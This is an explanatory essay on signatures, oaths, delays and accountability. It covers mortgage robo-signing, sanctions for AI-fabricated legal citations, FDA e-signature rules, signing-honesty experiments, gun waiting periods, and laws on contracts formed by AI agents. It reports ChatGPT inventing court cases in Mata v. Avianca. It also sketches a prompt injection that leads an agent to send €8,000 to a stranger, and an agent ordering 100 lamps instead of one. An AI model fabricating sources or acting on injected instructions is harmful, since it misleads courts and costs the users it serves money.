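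Wirt's 1824 solution, in which the Treasury Secretary kept the stamp himself, is simpler than any of this. The equivalent here is for the director to keep the key on her own device, so that the agent has to request each signature. Her approval and her signature are then one act, and no second record has to connect them. The drawback is that the agent must wait whenever she is asleep or in a meeting, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

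With forty contracts to sign, she could use Rankin's method and approve a single list that identifies each contract by its hash. The list would prove which contracts she approved, but neither it nor forty handwritten signatures would prove that she had read them.

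## Foreclosure affidavits and court filings signed without being checked

Between about 2004 and 2010, American mortgage companies filed huge numbers of sworn statements in court that the people signing them had barely looked at. Critics called the practice robo-signing, although people signed the documents by hand. Each document appeared to meet the law's requirements, with a named signer, an oath and a notary's stamp. Judges relied on these documents when deciding whether families would lose their homes.

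### What an affidavit of personal knowledge certifies

A mortgage servicer is a company that collects loan payments for the loan's owner. If the borrower stops paying, the servicer can foreclose, which means having the home sold to repay the debt. In 23 states this usually takes a court judgment, and servicers mostly ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when nobody really disputes the important facts.

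The servicer files an affidavit, a written statement made under oath, instead of calling a witness to testify. Cox (2010), in *Foreclosed Justice*, told a committee of Congress that the signer must have personal knowledge of the facts, as a witness at a trial would. The signer does not need to have met the borrower, and generally only needs to know how the company keeps its records and to have examined the ones for this loan. In the servicers' affidavits, signers typically claimed that they had custody of the records, knew what they contained and had attached true copies of the loan documents. The notary then certified that the signer had appeared in person and sworn to all of it.

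The affidavit mainly serves the evidentiary function, and the oath makes the signer somewhat more cautious, because lying under oath is a crime. If the homeowner does not contest the case, the affidavit is the judge's only evidence. Cox estimated that fewer than 6 per cent of the Maine homeowners who needed legal help could get it.

### Four hundred documents a day

In June 2010, Cox, a retired bank lawyer who volunteered for homeowners in Maine, questioned one of the signers, Jeffrey Stephan, under oath. Stephan led a document team at GMAC Mortgage. He said he handled 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, and might have handled 10,000 the previous December (*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010).

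Outside lawyers wrote each affidavit and filled in the amounts. Stephan's staff printed it and stamped his name on it. He compared the borrower's name and the main figures with those on a computer screen and signed. He did not read the other paragraphs or look at the attachments, and he agreed that he did not know whether the rest was true. His staff then took the papers to one of about six notaries in the department, but he never appeared before the notary. He had received three days' training for the job, and he knew that judges relied on what he signed.

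Stephan estimated that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents a day would have taken more than 33 hours. Signing that many in an eight-hour day leaves an average of 72 seconds for each. He also signed deeds and mortgage transfers, which may have gone faster, but that average still leaves very little time for checking.

Jeffrey Stephan had already testified about his work in a Florida case (*Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, 2009), and he told Cox that he had not changed his methods since. The Maine transcript spread further because Cox sent it to other lawyers defending homeowners. GMAC asked the court to stop Cox and fine him, but the court refused and sanctioned GMAC instead. In September 2010, GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, the ABA Journal reported.

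### Why nobody checked

Cox blamed the way servicers spent money. Employees who only signed papers cost less than staff who knew the files. Servicers also paid their outside lawyers a flat fee per case, with bonuses for the fastest, so lawyers earned nothing extra for spending time preparing a witness.

The rules for affidavits were based on the assumption that each signer would carefully review the file. GMAC had employees sign without that review, and it came to need hundreds of signatures a day. By Stephan's estimate, checking only the figures would have taken four to eight full-time employees. If a proper review of the whole file took an hour, the company would have needed fifty. A company that serviced 2.4 million loans could seemingly afford even fifty salaries, so the cost of checking cannot be the whole explanation. GMAC also faced few consequences for skipping the check. A Florida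 judge had sanctioned it in 2006 for the same kind of false testimony, and its lawyers had then issued a directive to correct the practice. The company ignored the directive, and the employee whose statements had led to the sanction later became Stephan's supervisor.

Having to appear before a notary should have limited how many affidavits Stephan could sign, since swearing 400 separate oaths a day would leave little time for anything else. But these notaries worked in his own department, and insisting on seeing him each time would have held up their employer's work.

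### The defence that the debts were real

National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* carried the statement in which GMAC blamed a "procedural error". GMAC said employees had signed affidavits without direct personal knowledge and without a notary present, but that it had found no false statements about loan balances or missed payments. This defence has some force, because most of the borrowers had probably stopped paying, and in those cases a proper affidavit would usually have led to the same judgment.

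But GMAC was in a poor position to know, because the affidavit was the step where somebody was supposed to check. Besides missed payments, a servicer has to prove who owns the loan, how much the borrower owes and that it sent the required warnings. Cox described a New York bankruptcy case in which JPMorgan Chase admitted that a loan transfer in its papers was fictitious. GMAC certified that it owned a loan that actually belonged to Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored mortgage company. Cox also cited a newspaper report that GMAC had brought three successive foreclosures on an Ohio mortgage that was not in default.

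Cox had no statistics on how common such errors were, but he estimated that courts denied more than 75 per cent of the servicers' motions when volunteer and legal aid lawyers in Maine opposed them. This estimate comes from an opponent of the servicers and covers only the cases those lawyers handled. A denial also meant only that the servicer had not proved its case on paper, and the borrower may still have owed money. Still, if a servicer's evidence usually failed when someone examined it, the servicer had little reason to be confident about its other cases.

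Enforcing the signing rules strictly achieved little when the Pavlinkos signed each other's wills by mistake, because everyone already knew what the couple had wanted. But if a court excused a false affidavit in an uncontested foreclosure, the judge would have only the servicer's assurance about its own records.

### What the 2012 settlement required and paid

Sworn statements by employees such as Stephan prompted federal and state investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement*. The five largest mortgage servicers settled in March 2012. The Department of Justice called the agreement the largest joint federal-state civil settlement ever obtained.

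The servicers had to provide $20 billion in relief to homeowners and pay $5 billion in cash to the federal and state governments. About $1.5 billion was for people who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011. The administrator planned to write to roughly 2 million of them, which would be $750 each if everybody claimed. That is very little for anyone who wrongly lost a home, though many recipients would have lost theirs anyway.

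The settlement also set standards for court documents. The order against GMAC's parent, Ally, published by the Alaska Department of Commerce, repeated the existing legal requirement that signers have personal knowledge. More usefully, it required the servicer to employ enough people and give them reasonable time to verify what they signed. An independent monitor oversaw compliance. Mondaq's *Final Agreement Filed in Attorneys General $25 Billion Settlement with Servicers* notes that the standards were to last three and a half years.

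### Lawyers who sign what an AI wrote

A lawyer's signature on a court filing makes a weaker claim than Stephan's affidavits did. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every written filing in a federal civil case, or the party must sign if there is no lawyer. Whoever files the document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that:

- it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay
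- its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law
- its factual claims have evidence behind them or will probably have it after further investigation

A lawyer who signs a court filing doesn't swear an oath or need a witness, and someone else may have written every word. Senior lawyers have always signed their juniors' drafts. Rule 11 requires only that the signer make a reasonable check, and a court can penalize a signer who doesn't.

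*Mata v. Avianca* was the first prominent case in which a lawyer signed a filing partly written by AI. A passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, which invented (or "hallucinated") court decisions. That lawyer was not admitted to practise in the court, so a colleague signed the brief, but did not look up the cases. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, the two lawyers at first stood by the citations. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes his finding of "conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". The judge did not object to lawyers using AI as such, and presumably would have objected just as much if a junior lawyer had invented the cases.

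Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, lists such decisions, including *Mata*, in a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The database omits fake citations that no court noticed, so it cannot show how often fake citations occur. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 entries worldwide in December 2025. By 23 November 2026 there were 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. In October, Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

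The most severe penalties have become heavier. In an Oregon case, sanctions and costs came to about $110,000. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports a $30,000 fine from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In June the Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. On 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely, partly for citing four cases that did not exist. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a judge asked her for copies of the cases, she sent 1,395 pages that did not include them. She had also neglected other clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so the fake cases alone might have brought a milder punishment.

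On 4 December the Nebraska Supreme Court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary counsel after she could not explain two fictitious citations in her brief and denied that AI had written that part. It also removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, without deciding where the cases had come from. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court repeated that lawyers must verify their sources whether or not they use AI. A rule based on the signature has the advantage that a judge can enforce it without working out what the software did.

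### Whether personal liability has changed behaviour

Fines did not prevent the early growth. Lawyers everywhere heard about *Mata*, yet Vaquill AI's count of American entries involving lawyers rises from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. Where courts ordered a payment, the median was $3,000, a weak deterrent to a lawyer who expects to save many hours and thinks getting caught is unlikely. Stanford CIS found that about 90 per cent of the firms in a sample of 114 cases were solo or small practices, where often nobody else reads a brief before it is filed.

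Some lawyers kept citing fake cases invented by AI even after a judge caught them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised it would not happen again and then did it again.

The number of cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and Charlotin adds older decisions as he finds them, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. He attributes it largely to better AI tools. That seems likely, since lawyers have hardly been using AI less, and if he is right, sanctions explain only part of the drop.

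A fairer test would compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. Both groups have access to the same improving tools and both can be fined, but only lawyers can lose their licence. A clearly faster fall in lawyers' errors would be decent evidence that the threat to their careers matters. The quarterly totals do not separate the two groups.

The errors are also becoming harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or misstated law. Anyone can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that a filing misdescribes it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who learned that his quotations were not in the decisions he cited. He removed the quotation marks but left the wrong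 descriptions in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court did not penalize the firm but made him pay $2,500 himself.

Liability seems to work best where someone else can easily check the document and has a reason to. An opposing lawyer benefits from finding a fake case in a filing. Most of the homeowners in Maine had nobody to look for false statements in an affidavit, which may be the main reason robo-signing went on for six years.

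Judges also reduce penalties for lawyers who admit their mistakes. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers had broken professional rules. The judge sanctioned two of them but spared the third, a local lawyer who took responsibility for the brief's errors even though he or she had received it at the last minute. Rewarding honesty gets false citations out of the record sooner. But if an apology afterwards is enough to avoid a penalty, busy lawyers have less reason to read a brief that arrives at the last minute.

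One response is to spell out what the signer has to check. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the legal authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Rule 11 already implies this. The more specific wording may help a little, because a lawyer who has checked nothing would have to make a plainly false statement instead of relying on a loose reading of "reasonable". But Stephan's affidavits were also very specific, and he signed them without reading them.

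### Signatures on drug and device records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an unusually detailed rule about who may use an electronic signature. The rule, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has been in force since 1997 and covers electronic records that the agency requires drug makers, device makers and others to keep. A typical example is the record of how a factory made one batch of tablets. If patients fall ill, inspectors want to know who approved that batch.

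Each electronic signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may ever use it. The company must verify that person's identity before issuing it. A signature that does not use biometrics (a fingerprint, for example) needs at least two components, such as a user name and password. The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. The system must link the signature to the record so that nobody can easily copy it to another record. Companies must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their signatures.

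An AI agent could prepare the batch record under this rule, but it could not sign as the quality manager with her password. She would break the rule by giving it the password, even if every entry was correct. The rule is much stricter than the law on the presidential autopen, which lets an aide operate the machine once the president has decided.

Requiring signers to state what their signature means would also be useful outside medicine. Readers of a legal brief can't tell whether the person who signed it wrote it, read it or did neither. If the signature came with a label such as "checked every citation", a court would know exactly what to ask about, and a lawyer who had only skimmed the brief could attest to less.

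Part 11 would not have stopped Stephan from signing unread documents. He was an identified employee using his own signature, and the rule sets no minimum time for review. If a person stays logged in while signing a series of records, only the first signature requires both identification components, and the rest require one. Stephan told Cox that he kept no log of what he signed. But Part 11's time stamps would have shown about 400 signatures in a working day, so an auditor could have seen the problem without taking testimony.

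### Signing for a machine's work

An AI agent could now compare every paragraph and attachment of 400 affidavits with the loan records in a day and list the ones that do not match. If an employee then signed a statement claiming personal knowledge of all 400 loans, that claim would be as false as Stephan's, even though the figures would be more reliable.

The employee could truthfully swear to something narrower: which system made the comparison, how she tested it, how many mistakes she found in a sample she checked by hand, and what she did about the mismatches. A judge would learn more from this than from the affidavits of 2009. Courts would have to decide whether such an affidavit is enough to take someone's home, and the homeowner would need a real chance to challenge the testing.

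Her signature would also give the homeowner someone to question. Cox knew to question Stephan because Stephan's name was on the affidavit, and little more than an hour and a half of questioning exposed a practice that GMAC had kept up for years. An agent can also answer questions about its work, perhaps in more detail, but only a person or a company can be penalized for a false answer.

Putting all of that responsibility on the signer would be unfair if she could not slow the work down. Stephan did not set his own workload or control the computer system whose figures he was confirming. GMAC decided how many people to hire, and a company that uses AI agents will likewise decide how many documents it expects one employee to answer for. Rule 11 ordinarily makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, and a similar rule for companies would give them a reason to hire the second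 signer.

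## Experiments on whether signing and waiting make people think

Jeffrey Stephan swore to mortgage affidavits without reading most of them, so signing and swearing plainly did not make him reflect. But his employer gave him hundreds of documents a day, and most people sign things far less often. Psychologists and economists have tested whether formalities have a cautionary effect on ordinary people. Such an effect could arise in three ways: the ceremony could draw attention to the act, a delay could give an impulse time to pass, and the effort could put people off.

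### Signing at the top of the form

People usually sign a tax return at the bottom, after filling in the figures. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) claimed that people report more honestly if they sign at the top, because the signature reminds them of their ethics before they have a chance to cheat.

In two laboratory experiments, students solved puzzles, reported their scores and travel expenses on a mock tax form, and were paid according to what they reported. They did not know that the researchers could check the scores. Students who signed a declaration of accuracy at the top of the form exaggerated less than those who signed at the bottom. The larger experiment also had a group that saw no declaration, and its reports did not differ detectably from those of students who signed at the bottom.

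A much bigger field experiment seemed to confirm the result. A car insurer in the south-eastern United States asked 13,488 customers for their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles (10 per cent) more than the others. Drivers can lower their premiums by reporting fewer miles, so those who signed at the top seemed to be more honest.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new experiments with 5,794 people. The last directly repeated the first laboratory experiment from the 2012 paper, and all five of that paper's authors joined the team for it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much people's reports differed when they signed first instead of last. A negative number means that people who signed first cheated less.

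| Experiment | People | What they could lie about | Effect of signing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, laboratory | 101 | Puzzle scores | −1.05 |
| 2012, laboratory | 60 | Puzzle scores | −0.53 |
| 2012, car insurer | 13,488 | Miles driven | −0.20 |
| 2020, first | 444 | Dice rolls | 0.11 |
| 2020, second | 408 | Anagrams solved | −0.01 |
| 2020, third | 442 | Anagrams solved | 0.05 |
| 2020, fourth | 743 | Anagrams solved | −0.05 |
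| 2020, fifth | 2,522 | Anagrams solved | 0.01 |
| 2020, repeat of first 2012 experiment | 1,235 | Puzzle scores | −0.04 |

None of the effects in the new experiments differs reliably from zero. There was a lot of cheating for a signature to prevent, since 56 per cent of the comparison group in the last experiment overstated their scores. By then other researchers had cited the 2012 paper 345 times and governments had tried to apply it. One local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to move a signature box.

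Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data already differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, which should rarely happen if the insurer had assigned customers at random. They posted the data, and in 2021 Data Colada, a blog about research methods, published an analysis with a team of anonymous researchers. Real drivers mostly cover moderate distances, but in this file every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was equally common and nobody had driven further. Thousands of customers had supposedly written down their mileage by hand without any tendency to round it. Half of the earlier readings were near-copies of the other half, in a different font. The blog concluded that someone had fabricated the data but could not tell from the file who had done it. The journal retracted the paper that year.

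The retraction and the failed replications discredit the claim about where to sign. Kristal and colleagues did not claim that signing is no better than not signing, because they had too little evidence. Their experiments also measured whether people lied for small sums, for example about a puzzle score. They did not test the cautionary function, which is about whether people think before they bind themselves.

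### Signing by hand and on a screen

If signing by hand makes people more serious, replacing it with a click might lose that benefit. *What's in a name?* (Chou, 2015) reported seven studies in which common electronic signatures failed to curb dishonesty. Chou attributed this to signers feeling less present in the document. One form of electronic signature preserved that feeling, so the failure was not simply due to signing electronically.

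*What's a Signature Worth?*, by Goedert, Nolan and Algrim, gives the figures for one of these studies. Participants signed by hand or electronically, rolled two 12-sided dice in private, and received as many tickets in a $50 raffle as the total they reported. Honest reports should average 13. The 28 people who signed by hand reported an average of 12.89, and the 31 who signed electronically reported 14.97. Only the electronic group's average is significantly above 13, but this does not establish that the two groups differ from each other. Comparing them directly with the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.08, which means that a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in twelve if the type of signature made no difference.

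The dice experiment by Kristal and colleagues used almost the same task as Chou's study, with 444 people, some reporting on paper and others online. All the groups overreported by similar amounts. The experiment was not meant to repeat Chou's study, so this is not a failed replication, but it is a reason to doubt that using a pen keeps people honest.

*The Signature Effect* (Kettle and Häubl, 2011) measured something closer to deliberation. People signed or printed their name on a blank sheet, supposedly for a study of handwriting, and then did an unrelated shopping task. In the first of four studies, 57 students chose a camera or a dishwasher and could uncover up to 45 facts about the models. Among those choosing cameras, which these students cared about more, the students who had signed looked at 37 facts and the others at 24. Among those choosing dishwashers, the students who had signed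 looked at fewer facts, 24 against 34, though that difference could easily be chance. In the second study, 53 people visited a running-shoe shop. Signing led keen runners to try on more pairs and people with no interest in running to try on fewer.

Kettle and Häubl suggest that signing brings to mind whichever part of a person's identity the situation calls for. If so, signing would be an unreliable safeguard, because someone who finds mortgages dull might read even less of one after signing the first page. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The camera study split 57 people into six groups, averaging fewer than ten each, and several results in the series were significant only under a one-tailed test, which is a less strict standard. Nobody in these studies had to read or agree to the paper they signed.

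In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Kettle (2011) reports that signing blindfolded or with a capped pen had the same effect, while looking at one's own earlier signature did not. Typing a password or a bank PIN also seemed to have this effect. If these results are right, a stored signature inserted by an AI agent would have no psychological effect on the user, but typing a PIN would. It is unclear whether any independent team has directly repeated these studies or Chou's. Both deserve caution until one does, partly because the 2012 laboratory results came from small groups.

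### Agreeing without opening the terms

Online contracts are a more direct test of whether agreeing makes people read. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

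One or two readers in a thousand are probably too few to protect other buyers, though economists had often argued that a careful minority would do so by punishing sellers with bad terms. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler 2012) found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it, and that those who did were equally likely to buy whatever it said.

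Ignoring the terms of a cheap program may be sensible, since reading them takes more time than the likely loss justifies. People presumably take more care when buying a house. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that an act of agreement by itself makes people pay attention. Bakos and colleagues thought the main obstacle was the work of reading and understanding the terms, which an AI agent can do for every purchase. If enough shoppers used agents that rejected bad terms, the careful minority might become large enough to influence the terms sellers offer.

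### Waiting for a handgun

The best evidence on delay comes from American waiting-period laws, which make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before taking the weapon home. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses changes in these laws from 1970 to 2014 to estimate their effect. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a waiting period at some point in those years.

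Their method, called difference in differences, compares the change in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years. In simplified form, the model is:

log of death rate = state effect + year effect + β × waiting period + γ × background checks + other factors

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for national trends. The waiting-period variable is 1 when a state has such a law and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of the wait. The other factors include income, poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population.

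By this estimate, waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17 per cent, or roughly 36 deaths a year in an average state. The estimated 7 to 11 per cent cut in gun suicides did not hold up when the model included a separate long-term trend for each state.

A state that passes a gun law may be changing in other ways at the same time, so the researchers looked separately at 19 states that had not chosen their waiting period. The Brady Act, a federal law, imposed a five-day wait on them from February 1994 to November 1998. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17 per cent. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so people who had to wait for a gun do not seem to have turned to other weapons.

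A fall of 17 per cent still seems large for a law that delays only new purchases, since many killers use a gun they already have. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* examined six classes of gun law and found that the effects of individual policies after five or more years were generally small and very uncertain. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), from the research organisation RAND, found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides.

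Newer studies mostly concern suicide, and they support an effect but disagree on its size. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) studied Wisconsin, which repealed a 48-hour wait in June 2015. Powell compared it with states that had kept their waits and estimated that handgun suicides rose by about 30 per cent over the next four years, a result that just reaches the usual level of statistical significance. Wisconsin's rate had often been higher than that of any comparison state, so no weighted average of those states could match it well. Powell therefore also used Wisconsin to help model the other states.

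*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 12 per cent. An earlier version (Compta and Hadah, 2025) found a smaller overall reduction that was not statistically significant. The newer version also found that after states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5 per cent and suicides by other methods rose by 12.6 per cent. Repealing a waiting period for guns should not affect suicides by other methods more than gun suicides, so something else was probably changing in those states.

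### Time to reconsider or effort that deters

Luca and colleagues suggest that anger or despair may pass during the wait, that the opportunity for violence may pass, or that the delay may deter people who want a gun for a temporary bad reason. Their estimates do not separate these explanations. Two results suggest that the time matters more than the effort, though neither is decisive. The effect was not confined to states where buyers need a permit, so it does not depend on that extra paperwork. Hadah and colleagues also found that each additional day of waiting was associated with fewer gun suicides. A buyer must return to the shop once whether the wait is two days or seven, so the extra days add little effort.

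Effort probably matters too, because people are less likely to avoid a wait if doing so takes effort. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, which found that the laws reduced gun suicides by about 5 per cent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without such a law, presumably because some buyers closer to the border drove across it. RAND (2026) has also become more confident that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides, but getting a permit combines effort, vetting and often delay, so this is weak evidence about which of them works.

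The evidence that ceremony makes people pay more attention is much weaker. The claim that an ordinary signature makes people think is based more on lawyers' intuition than on evidence. The experiments tested a signature on a form, a name on a blank sheet and a click on a website. None tested a German notary reading a contract aloud or two witnesses watching someone sign a will, which could work better because another person is present and may ask a question.

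Consumer law often puts the delay after the contract instead of before it. A cooling-off right lets a buyer cancel within a fixed period, such as the 14 days that EU law gives for most online purchases. There seems to be little good data on how often people use these rights. They probably seldom do, because the buyer must know about the right, reconsider unprompted and take the trouble to cancel. A handgun buyer who loses interest during a waiting period can drop the purchase just by not returning to the shop. The evidence on waiting periods therefore does not apply to cooling-off rights, even though both give people time to think.

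### A delay before an AI agent acts

Although an AI agent doesn't act on impulse, its user may. Someone who wanted to sell all their shares at two in the morning once had to wait for their broker's office to open, but an agent can place the order immediately. A delay would require the person to still want the same thing later, as waiting periods for gun purchases are meant to do.

A delay also gives the user time to catch the agent's mistakes. If a prompt injection causes an agent to send €8,000 to a stranger, a two-day hold gives the user two days to notice the pending payment and stop it. Like the two-week rule for German land contracts, the hold allows time to check the facts, and this benefit does not depend on anybody's emotions. It works only if the user learns of the payment through a channel the agent cannot alter, and if the hold lasts longer than the user usually goes without checking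 that channel.

The default when the user does nothing matters at least as much as the length of the wait. If the payment goes out unless she cancels it, she is like a buyer with a cooling-off right, and she may well ignore the notice as software shoppers ignore licences. If she has to confirm the payment or it lapses, ignoring the notice leads to a late payment rather than the loss of €8,000. Requiring confirmation is closer to a gun law, under which the buyer has to return to the shop. Confirming also takes attention, so the requirement suits a few large or unusual acts better than a week's groceries.

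Waiting usually takes people some effort, but it takes a software agent none. If an agent submits 5,000 applications on Monday under a two-day rule, all 5,000 will go through on Wednesday. An agent can also look for a provider that imposes no delay with much less effort than a gun buyer needs to drive 50 miles to another state. A legislator who wants fewer applications would still need a cap or some friction.

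## Laws that let machines make contracts, and the acts they leave out

In the late 1990s, American lawmakers wanted to make commerce easier, because companies already ordered stock by computer while older statutes still required paper and ink. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had counted more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their cancelled cheques. The main response was a model statute, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article from the law firm Proskauer.

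### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Under the uniform act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because it is electronic. If another law requires writing or a signature, an electronic version satisfies the requirement. Section 14 goes further and allows machines to form a contract without a person taking part.

The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". Section 14 lets two such agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Massachusetts enacted that sentence unchanged (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges delivery. Nobody at either company intends that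 particular contract, but the drafters thought it was enough that people had programmed and deployed the machines.

Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. According to the official comments, a purchase order is attributable to the buyer whether she signs it by typing her name, an employee with authority signs it for her, or her computer sends it when stock reaches a set level. The section applies the existing rules for paper to electronic dealings. The seller can prove attribution in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked.

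That kind of proof suited the risks of 1999. If a buyer claimed that a hacker had sent the order, a working password check was decent evidence against that claim. But if a prompt injection misled her own agent, the check does not show whether she wanted the goods.

The drafters called an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and assumed that it could act only within its preset programming. They also foresaw software that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition with that in mind. An AI agent fits the definition, but the drafters' reasoning applies to it less well. A carmaker that sets a reorder level has decided when to buy, whereas someone who tells an AI agent to keep the kitchen stocked leaves most of the decisions to the agent. A better reason to hold the user to the contract is that she chose the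 agent and can limit its budget, while the seller sees only an order.

Under Section 15, a message counts as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if no individual knows it is there. A user whose agent sorts her email may therefore have legally received a notice she has never seen.

Congress passed a federal counterpart in 2000, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). It also protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

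### Model rules from the United Nations and Europe

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is meant to supplement electronic commerce laws that more than a hundred jurisdictions have based on UNCITRAL's earlier texts (UN Information Service, 2024). In December, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the model law without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). The model law has no force until a legislature enacts it.

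The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting defines automated systems to include those that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input can produce different results. Language models often work this way, so courts would not have to stretch this definition to cover them, as the American drafters expected courts to do with theirs. Article 5 protects contracts that no human reviewed. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. The user cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, although other law may govern the legal consequences of attribution.

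The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that proposes legal reforms, wrote rules for consumers. Its fellows adopted them on 15 April 2025, as the institute announced in *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). These are also only proposals. The institute calls an AI agent a "digital assistant" and, like American law, treats it as a tool.

The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Article 6 requires the assistant's supplier to have the consumer confirm a contract, let her object to it, or let her opt out entirely. For a user who ignores her messages, requiring confirmation is safer than letting her object. Article 12 deals with suppliers' conflicts of interest. Article 15 requires suppliers to warn users about trading partners the suppliers know to be problematic. Article 22 limits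 attribution if the assistant acts in a way one could not reasonably expect.

At that webinar Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the rules really treat assistants as tools, because several provisions resemble the law on human agents. She also worried that the rules were unfair to traders and might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission shared the second concern.

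### An agent told to buy one lamp buys 100

Suppose a woman tells her AI agent to buy one $40 desk lamp, and it orders 100, for $4,000, from a shop whose website processes orders automatically. In the United States, section 14 lets the two programs form the contract, and the law would probably attribute the order to her. A human assistant who made the same mistake might not have bound her, because under agency law that depends on whether the assistant had authority or she had led the shop to believe so. Treating software as a tool can therefore be harsher on the user than treating it as a legal agent.

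Under Section 10 of the uniform act, the woman could cancel the order if she had typed 100 herself by mistake and the site had given her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She would have to notify the shop promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the lamps, and not have used or benefited from them. A shop can avoid this rule by showing a confirmation page, as the drafters hoped shops would.

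But the comments limit this right to mistakes that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Here the woman's own agent made the mistake, which the drafters call a system error. She could still cancel if she and the shop had agreed on a security procedure, she followed it, and the shop did not but would have caught the error if it had. The procedure might, for example, require the shop to check every order against a limit she had registered, but few shoppers have such an agreement.

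That leaves the ordinary law of mistake, which the shop's terms cannot exclude. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a widely used summary of American contract law, a person can escape a contract because of her own serious mistake if she did not bear the risk of it and either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop should suspect a mistake if someone orders a hundred lamps for a one-bedroom flat, but not if she orders a hundred envelopes. A court might also decide that she took the risk by giving the agent her card without a spending limit.

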